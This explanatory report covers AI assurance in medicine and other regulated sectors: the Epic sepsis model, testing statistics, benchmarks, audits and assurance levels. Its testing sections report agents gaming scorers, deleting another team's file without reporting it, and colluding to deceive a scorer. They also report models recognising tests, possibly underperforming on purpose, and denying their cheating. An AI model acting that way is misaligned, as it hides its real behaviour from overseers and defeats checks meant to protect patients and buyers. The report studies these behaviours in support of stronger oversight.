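# Auditors, mandatory testing and oversight institutions for AI in regulated sectors

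## Why do people need substitutes for trust in AI?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, judging and communicating whether people can rely on an AI system. It matters most in sectors such as medicine, banking and hiring, where an error can harm someone's health or deprive them of savings or a job, and where the people who depend on a system usually cannot check it. Other industries have long faced this problem. Airline passengers and patients rely on required tests, independent inspectors, and public bodies that supervise the inspectors, rather than inspecting engines or running drug trials themselves. Such arrangements are substitutes for trust because they let people rely on something they cannot judge themselves. Governments have begun to extend them to AI. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on interviews with 15 assurance practitioners and experts, points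 to the European Union's AI Act and to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms.

### A hospital buys a sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is involved in a third of American hospital deaths, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals began using it. Epic's documentation, which requires a customer login, lists an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

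In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three outside studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients at 11 sites, and found a combined result of 0.65. Results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the result does not cover an untuned copy. False alarms also remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case arising in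 the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the old one. A buyer could not have told from Epic's figures alone that they were much too high for the old version and about right for the new one.

So the hospital does not know how well the model will work on its own patients. It can find out by running the model silently before anyone acts on the alerts, as Patel and colleagues recommend, but this takes data, staff and the vendor's cooperation. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 70.7% of hospitals using such models in 2024 checked the accuracy of most or all of them, and 56.9% checked for bias. The Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a hospital group, and the firm KLAS Research surveyed 25 health system executives, some of whom said checking can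 be difficult when the AI is built into a vendor's platform (Healthcare Innovation, *Survey*, 2026). Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI got models from their records vendor. Chauhan (2026), in *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, writes that small practices have the same legal and clinical exposure as large health systems but none of the informatics oversight.

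Patients know even less. Few will know that a model has scored them, and fewer still will know that someone at the hospital chose the cut-off score above which a nurse comes to their bed.

MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many AI sepsis tools have run without any review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices in the United States. Bayesian Health was the first company to win clearance for an AI system that monitors patients for sepsis continuously. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) dates that decision to April 30, 2026. If a maker has never submitted a tool, the FDA has no application file from which to judge it.

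### Why reputation and disclosure leave a gap

Reputation protects buyers when they can tell what they got after the purchase. Economists distinguish between search goods, which buyers can inspect beforehand, experience goods, which they can judge by using them, and credence goods, which are hard to judge even after use. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) argues that many AI services have features of credence goods. Users can see the price, interface and speed, but have only an imperfect view of reliability and the eventual consequences of errors.

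Epic's first sepsis model shows how experience with a tool can mislead. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. Across predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis. A hospital that judged the tool by how often its high scores matched the eventual diagnosis would have overestimated its ability to detect sepsis early.

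Sellers usually know more than buyers because they have the training data, the failed tests and the complaints. If buyers cannot tell careful work from careless work, they have no reason to pay extra for careful work, and careful sellers bear costs that their rivals avoid while making the same claims. Economists call the result adverse selection. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think the market for the most capable AI systems is prone to it. There is some evidence that buyers lose out as well. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, found that information gaps about the quality of AI systems harmed adoption, and that even partial disclosure could improve people's decisions.

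Brundage and colleagues argue against making companies publish everything, because some details ought to stay confidential. A developer that explained exactly how its model might help someone build a biological weapon, or how its safeguards work, would be helping the people it wants to stop. Much of the remaining information takes an expert to interpret. Outsiders can also rarely tell from a published score exactly how the test was run, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the sepsis record also supports it. The argument for confidentiality is much stronger for weapons research than for a table of accuracy figures by hospital, which nobody could misuse.

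### The argument that distrust is reasonable

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public is right to distrust AI unless accountable institutions vouch for it. Companies, however, often treat this distrust as a misunderstanding that better explanations would correct.

Knowles and Richards start from the fact that most people are subject to AI without choosing it. A loan applicant has no say in the bank's scoring model, so withholding trust does not reduce the use of a bad model the way a boycott reduces sales of a bad product. People also cannot assess these systems one at a time, because they lack the expertise, the systems keep multiplying, and often nobody has told them that AI is involved. Modern societies handle this complexity through trust in institutions, by which Knowles and Richards mean the wider body of rules and enforcement, not the firms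 that make the products. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they look for three things in such an institution: recognisable signs of what counts as trustworthy, norms backed by visible penalties, and officials who have the power to enforce those norms and are themselves accountable. In 2021 AI had many statements of principle but little else, so on this view distrust is a reasonable response to missing safeguards.

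They conclude that the public needs "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors", rather than knowledge of how a model works. They even suggest that public explanations could erode trust, by implying that each person is expected to judge the model themselves.

The argument is theoretical, and Knowles and Richards did not measure anyone's trust. If people respond to signs of oversight, a meaningless certificate may reassure them as well as a sound one. Knowles and Richards allow for this by counting certification only when it is backed by a genuine audit. Whether oversight deserves trust therefore depends on whether its checks catch bad systems.

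### The main substitutes

- Testing: someone measures how the system behaves under stated conditions, so that a buyer can compare the result with what the job requires.
- Audit: an examiner looks at things the buyer cannot see, compares them with stated criteria and reports a conclusion.
- Licensing: a public authority forbids sale or use until the maker has shown that the product meets set conditions.
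- Liability: courts make those responsible for harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent failures that their customers could not foresee.
- Insurance: an insurer agrees to cover losses for a premium, and so puts its own money behind its judgement of the risk.
- Disclosure: the maker publishes facts about the system, and experts, rivals and journalists scrutinise them on behalf of everyone else.

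Substitutes for trust differ most in who has to prove what. Under liability alone, an injured person must usually show that something went wrong. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argues that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems work as claimed. Licensing is the strictest way to require this. The agency thought it impractical to license every AI system, and it recorded the objection that licences favour large established companies over new entrants.

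### Terms

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use words such as audit, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. The table gives these words' usual meanings, with invented examples from the sepsis case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test, or evaluation | A measurement of how an AI system behaves under stated conditions | An analyst runs the model on last year's patients and calculates its AUROC |
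| Validation | A check that a model works for its intended use, on data and in conditions like those it will meet | The hospital runs the model silently on its own wards |
| Audit | A structured examination of a system or organisation (the auditee) against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An examiner reviews the vendor's data, test records and handling of updates, then reports whether they meet the criteria |
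| Assurance | The wider activity of measuring, judging and communicating whether people can rely on a system | All of the above, along with other methods such as impact assessments |
| Certification | A formal statement that a person, product or organisation meets a standard | A certificate for the model, or for the analyst who tested it |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify | A national body approves the firm that issues the certificates |

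Assessors also differ in their ties to the auditee. In a first-party assessment, a company checks its own work. Groves and colleagues call an assessment second-party when the assessor has a contract with the auditee, and third-party only when there is no such contract. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for independent auditors whom the auditee may well be paying. Because usage varies, a reader told that a third party has checked a system still needs to find out whether the auditee paid for the check.

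A company's own staff can see everything, but outsiders have little reason to believe them. An academic who tests the public product is believable but may miss anything the product doesn't reveal. Audits try to combine an insider's access with an outsider's freedom to report. How well they succeed varies widely, so Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

### From standard to regulator

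A check that strangers can rely on usually involves several bodies. First, an established body consults on and approves a standard, which sets out what a product or process must achieve. A tester then measures the system as the standard prescribes. An auditor examines the result, how the tester got it, and whatever else the criteria cover, then states a conclusion, which may lead to a certificate. A hospital is no more able to judge the auditor than the model, so an accreditor vouches for the auditor's competence. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this. The regulator gives the arrangement force by deciding which systems need a check, whose reports count, and what happens to those who fail or cheat.

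Testing, auditing and accreditation all depend on the standard being applied. Suppose a standard had required a sepsis model to reach an AUROC of 0.80 without specifying which predictions to count. At Michigan, Epic's first model would have passed comfortably on predictions from the whole stay and failed badly on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The tester, the auditor and the accreditor could all have done their jobs correctly and still certified a tool that gave doctors almost no warning.

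### Regulated sectors and general-purpose models

In this report, a sector is regulated when the law sets conditions on who may operate or what they may sell, and a standing authority can inspect, refuse approval and punish violations. These rules tend to depend on what a product is for. According to FDA slides, American device law excludes software functions intended for administering a health care facility, for electronic patient records and for some kinds of clinical decision support. A sepsis model fits this approach because it has one task, and a regulator can assess how well the model performs it.

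The same general-purpose model can draft a doctor's notes, answer a patient's question, suggest a billing code and screen job applicants. Brundage and colleagues point out that earlier technologies mostly arrived in one domain at a time, whereas these models are entering many critical sectors at once. Hospitals have already adopted them faster than the rules have adapted. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that the most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. The FDA reissued its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the guidance does not directly address documentation assistants or medical chatbots.

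Testing a model once, centrally, would not be enough. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) rejects the idea that general-purpose models call for general-purpose evaluations, because patients, data and the meaning of benefit vary from one clinic to the next. Testing only at the clinic would not be enough either, since a hospital can test a note-writing tool in its own clinics but has to rely on what others say about the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model. They want audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, alongside separate checks in each sector where the models are used.

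## What can testing prove about an AI system?

Audits of developers and checks inside each sector both depend on tests. A test shows how one version of a system behaved on one set of cases under one set of conditions. Anyone who relies on the result has to infer how the system will behave on other cases. That inference can fail because the test cases were too few or unlike real ones, or because the graders missed errors. The inference also depends on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it, which is no longer a safe assumption for some AI models.

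### A test from start to finish

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads a patient's record and drafts the list of medicines the patient should take at home. The hospital starts by defining the use as drafting lists for adults leaving its medical wards, with a pharmacist reviewing each draft. Good results for that use would be weak evidence of how well the tool would work for children, or in a clinic where nobody has time to read the drafts.

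The hospital then picks a measure and a pass mark. An average quality score could stay high even if one draft in a thousand contained a lethal dose, so the hospital counts the drafts that contain a dangerous error and accepts no more than 1 in 10,000. A sensible limit depends on how much harm such an error does and how often staff already make it. The hospital should set the limit before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the tool has met.

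The test cases should be a random sample of the patients the hospital expects to treat. A vendor who chose the cases might leave out the untidy records, even without meaning to. The cases must also not appear in the tool's training data, since the tool could then reproduce memorized answers. For this reason, Gray Swan uses private test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading AI models.

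The tester runs the tool in the version that staff will use, with the same settings and surrounding software. Developers sometimes have good reasons to depart from this. When OpenAI compared its GPT-6 Astra model with rivals on computer tasks, it left out protections that its customers normally get, so that every model worked under the same conditions. That made the comparison fairer, but the set-up it tested was not the one its customers use. (OpenAI reports that Astra does better still with the protections on.)

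A pharmacist then grades each draft against the patient's record, ideally without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote it. This is slow, so testers often hand the grading to another AI model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. For computing tasks, Efroni plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect automatically when a model takes them. This gives a dependable count, but only for the planted opportunities.

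Finally, the tester reports how many drafts the graders read, how many contained dangerous errors, and what range of error rates fits those numbers. Finding no dangerous errors in 50 drafts is much weaker evidence than finding none in 50,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pharmacists find no dangerous errors at all. The true rate could still be above zero, since a tool that rarely fails will often get through a test by luck. Call the chance of a dangerous error on each draft *p*, and assume that the drafts are independent, so that the result on one does not change the odds on the next. The chance of *n* clean drafts in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set that chance at 5%:

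(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 drafts with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 drafts with no errors, or a larger sample if the graders find any.

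| Dangerous errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Drafts needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 78,000 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the tool is safe enough, but that chance also depends on how likely the tool was to be safe before it was tested.

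A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each draft would need 2,500 hours to grade 30,000, well over a year of full-time work. Pharmacists also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of the dangerous ones, the bound becomes 3/(0.8*n*), and the hospital needs 37,500 clean drafts instead of 30,000.

### Subgroups, updates and repeated trials

A low bound on the error rate across all patients doesn't rule out a high rate in a small group. If 2% of patients have severe kidney disease, which changes the safe dose of many drugs, a test of 30,000 drafts will include about 600 of them. Even if those 600 drafts contain no errors, the test shows only that the error rate for these patients is below 1 in 200. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 for each of ten groups takes 30,000 error-free drafts per group, or 300,000 in all. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold at once, it can allow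 each group only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, and the total rises to about 530,000. The same arithmetic limits what an employer can learn about how a hiring tool treats small groups.

An update can invalidate these results. The 30,000 clean drafts came from one version of the tool, and if the vendor replaces the underlying language model, the hospital has no bound for the new one. Some changes are harmless, such as a new typeface, but retraining a language model or rewording its standing instructions can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The hospital can save some work by running the new version on the old cases and grading only the drafts that changed. Otherwise it has to repeat the test or give a good reason why the old evidence still applies. Either way, it should keep monitoring the tool in use.

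The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, which is an easy assumption to violate. A tester short of records might run 3,000 of them ten times each and report 30,000 trials. If all ten runs on a record always give the same result, they count as one trial, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Usually the runs are only partly correlated. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of runs per record and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 runs count as about 5,500 independent trials, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 1,800.

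A newer difficulty is that when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) work together, cheating can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports this from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because such failures cluster, a thousand runs without a failure may only mean that no agent happened to start cheating. Testers also may not know that their agents are in contact. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, all meant to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

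### When test cases differ from real use

Even a perfect test of 30,000 drafts gives a bound only for the kind of patient in the sample. Imagine that the hospital tested the tool on its own electronic records, but that 1% of its patients arrive from elsewhere with their history on scanned paper. The test contained none of these patients, so their error rate could be anything, including 100%. If a share *w* of real cases is missing from the test, the bound on the overall rate is

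*w* + (1 − *w*) × 3/*n*

With *w* at 1%, the true rate could be slightly over 1 in 100, about a hundred times the rate the hospital thought it had ruled out. Testing more patients of the original kind shrinks only the second term. To shrink the first, the hospital has to find out which cases are missing and include them.

People can change the conditions too. A pharmacist taking part in a test reads every draft closely. After six months of good drafts, the same pharmacist may skim them, and more of the tool's errors will reach patients even though the tool is no worse. This is one reason for clinical validation on the wards.

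### Do benchmarks measure the job?

Much of the public evidence about general-purpose models comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

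*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading in its account of an earlier round. A task's score is the share of its listed requirements that the work meets. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI, because a manager would send back anything less. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader who checked only that the report contained data and a clear conclusion might have passed it.

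Hong and colleagues think benchmarks differ from real work partly because their makers design them to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them, much as schools coach pupils for an exam.

The 17-point gap comes from one organisation's work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the earlier round had only 11 tasks. The gap is good evidence that two models with the same index score can differ a lot at a particular job, but much weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would do better at a bank or a hospital. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but rated it poor at software engineering. They left out government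 and real estate to focus on fields where the best models will matter most, so a government department would learn little from their ranking.

A single score can also hide strengths and weaknesses that cancel out. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. A company buying a model to write code would do better to ignore the overall score.

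The choice of measure matters just as much when people do the grading. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's, and count only the projects where the AI did at least as well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time. Epoch's method gives credit for every requirement met, while the Index gives none for work that falls just short, so the same model could score 65% by Epoch's method and 16% on the Index. Partial credit makes sense when somebody will correct the draft, but the stricter measure is the better guide when nobody will.

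Regulators should check that a benchmark is sound before writing a score on it into a rule. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not find enough information to judge the other four.

### Passing by cheating

A system can also pass a test by satisfying the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan measures this by giving AI agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and counting the share of runs in which they cheat. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. An automatic check that measured only free space would have recorded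 the run as a success.

Gray Swan published its results for 20 models in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5, so a buyer can infer little about this risk from the model family alone.

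The estimates are rough because the test has only 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Opus 5.5's cheating rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) is too small to justify choosing one over the other, but the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large for this margin of error to explain. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. In Gray Swan's tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an agent, some of Google's newest models were among the most resistant. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

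Other testers have also found cheating to be common, at rates that vary with the tasks and the definition of cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute tested for cybersecurity tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute counted any action that was outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, so its figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

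When graders miss cheating, test scores overstate what an AI system can do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating considerably but didn't eliminate it.

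### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell, at least sometimes, that they are being tested. Their developers find signs of this in the reasoning that models write out before acting. Researchers at Anthropic warn that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and they found signs of such recognition in some of their own audit runs. For their main case studies they picked runs in which the model had not mentioned being tested, but they consider this far from enough, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

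There is evidence that written reasoning is an incomplete record. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, cites the researcher Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. A tester who looked only for such rationales would have missed the other 28%. The finding is about cheating, but the same caution applies to test recognition.

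Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and always behaves well on those, but fails on 1% of the cases it takes for real. The test will show a failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more trials makes the tester more confident in the wrong figure. If the model recognises every test case, it can complete 30,000 trials without a failure and still fail 1% of the time in use. In principle, a model could also do worse in tests than in use, for example if it did badly on purpose because a high score would lead to restrictions.

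Regulators have already encountered products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. The company's engineers did that deliberately, but a language model may learn in training to detect a test and behave differently without anyone intending it. Investigators may then have no engineer to question or line of code to find.

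The risk that a system will recognise a test depends on the system and the test. A statistical model that turns blood pressure and temperature into a sepsis score cannot recognise one. A language model has little evidence that it is being tested if it drafts medication lists from real records while staff write the official lists and its drafts go unused, because its inputs are the same as they would be in use. The risk is highest in staged scenarios. To test whether an agent would leak confidential files, a tester has to invent a company, some files and a temptation, any of which may look artificial. Regulators nevertheless need staged scenarios to test for rare and serious misconduct, because they cannot simply wait for real cases.

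### Validation or explanation?

Although tests can mislead in many ways, several writers on medicine argue that regulators should require validation rather than require that a system explain its answers, for instance by listing the inputs that counted most towards a score. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had good evidence that it did work, and London thinks this evidence is worth more than a plausible theory, because plausible theories in medicine have often turned out to be wrong.

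Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, add that the explanations are poor. A common method colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's answer. The colours don't show whether the model used those parts sensibly, but a doctor who sees the right part of the lung highlighted may assume that it did. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, as a more direct way to find out whether a model is safe.

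Language models can describe their reasons fluently, which makes the problem worse. Axios reported that when the AI Security Institute questioned models that had cheated, their answers often did not acknowledge the cheating. Such a model could easily satisfy a rule that required only an explanation.

Rudin (2019), a critic of this position, agrees that explanations added afterwards can mislead. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough for people to read in full, such as a short table of points, and argues that for many problems with well-organised data these are about as accurate as opaque models. The proposal suits credit scores and many medical risk scores, but it doesn't help with general-purpose language models, whose billions of internal values nobody can read in that way.

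*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) presents the hardest case for defenders of validation. It describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals treated them as emergencies and gave them intensive care. A test on past records would have confirmed this pattern, but a hospital that acted on it would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Doctors who could read the model saw the mistake at once. A trial that followed patients after the hospital began using the model could also have exposed it, but only after some of them had been harmed.

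An explanation can point to a test that nobody had thought of running. For example, the suspicion that Epic's first sepsis model relied on doctors' own orders is a reason to test separately the predictions it made before any order, though only the test can show how poor they were. People also need explanations to contest decisions. Someone who has lost a loan or a job needs to know the reason, and validation can't provide it because a system's average accuracy doesn't explain an individual decision.

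For most systems, then, regulators have good grounds to make validation a condition of use and to treat explanations as a supplement. Those grounds weaken as the failures that matter become rarer. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need to run about three million trials of a single version without a failure. When that is impractical, the only evidence available may be about how the system works or how its maker built it.

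## What does an audit examine beyond test results?

An auditor learns how a company builds and runs an AI system by reading documents and logs, interviewing staff, and inspecting the company's controls, meaning the procedures and technical barriers that should prevent mistakes. The auditor combines this evidence with tests because each source has gaps that the others can fill.

### How an auditor checks a claim

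Suppose an AI developer tells a hospital that it never releases a new version of its model until that version has passed a set of safety tests. The auditor starts with the written policy, which lists the required tests and who may approve a release. The policy is evidence only of what the company intended, so the auditor compares it with the timestamped logs of test results and releases. If a version was released on Monday and its tests didn't finish until Wednesday, the claim is false, even if the version passed every test.

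The logs may also make the testing process look better than it was. Staff might have rerun a failed test until the model passed, or a manager might have approved exceptions in a private message. The auditor therefore interviews engineers and managers individually about the last few releases. Then the auditor checks the control, for instance by asking an engineer to try to release an untested version and watching whether the software blocks it. Finally, the auditor reruns some of the tests, because a company can follow its policy and still use tests that are too easy.

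Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims in this way and to evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both jobs are hard because developers' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify, and nobody has yet written detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

Buck, of Redwood Research, thinks that proposals like this one conflate two kinds of work. Some assessors generate facts, for example by attacking a company's network to see if they can get in. Others analyse evidence, most of it supplied by the company, and judge whether it supports the company's conclusions. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills differ so much. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. This allows for Buck's division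 of labour, and lets whoever judges the evidence ask the specialists to gather more.

### A trial of one procedure

Left to themselves, two auditors may interview different people and ask them different questions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a standard procedure with four tools:

- A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use.
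- An interview protocol contains questions for everyone with a part in the system, including its users and the people it affects.
- A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage, so that the assessor can rate both the process and its results.
- A report template, which borrows from business accounting, includes recommendations for improving the system.

The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They then interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the procedure is comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of the assessment within a project matters.

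The trial covered only two cases, and the researchers applied the procedure themselves, so it does not show whether someone else with the same materials would reach the same findings. The experts could say only how useful the procedure seemed to them. Kim and colleagues accept that a one-off assessment might find similar problems, but they think a standard procedure is more consistent and makes systems easier to compare. They call for larger and longer studies. They also assume, without trying to show it, that a well-run process leads to a better system. The assumption is plausible, but every audit of how a company works depends on it to some degree.

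### Why audit the whole company?

Kim and colleagues assess one system at a time. Brundage and colleagues argue that with a frontier developer, an auditor can be right about the system in question and still be wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product, while staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
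- The company changes the software around the model. A looser filter or a new tool can alter a system's behaviour even though the model is the same.
- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the task into many small steps.
- The company guards its public service well and its training servers badly. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without any of the safeguards.

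They therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of how a company used its chips can point to a training run the company never mentioned. Knowing who wrote a safety report, and what they stood to gain from it, helps an auditor decide how much to trust the report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, and Apollo thinks that some of the worst risks arise in that period. For example, a model could tamper with the training of its successor. How serious this risk is depends partly on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs, which no test of the model can establish. Apollo evaluates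 AI models for a living and would benefit from wider access, but the point about monitoring holds regardless.

The case for auditing the whole company is strongest when the people who could be harmed are not its customers. A hospital that uses a developer's public model has good reason to ask about changed settings and the security of patient data, but less reason to pay for an investigation of the developer's unreleased research models, although the wider public may want one.

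Some companies have internal audit departments, which check the company's work with some independence from the teams that make its products. Their staff are there all year and know where to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless consider them too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. They point to Boeing, whose own employees represented the aviation regulator in certifying the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, however, accepts that sufficiently independent insiders can carry out some open-ended assessments. An internal audit department can help a board find problems. An outside auditor can also use its records, but should recheck a sample of them.

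### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API (an interface for sending it requests), with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
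| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and staff followed the release procedure for this model |
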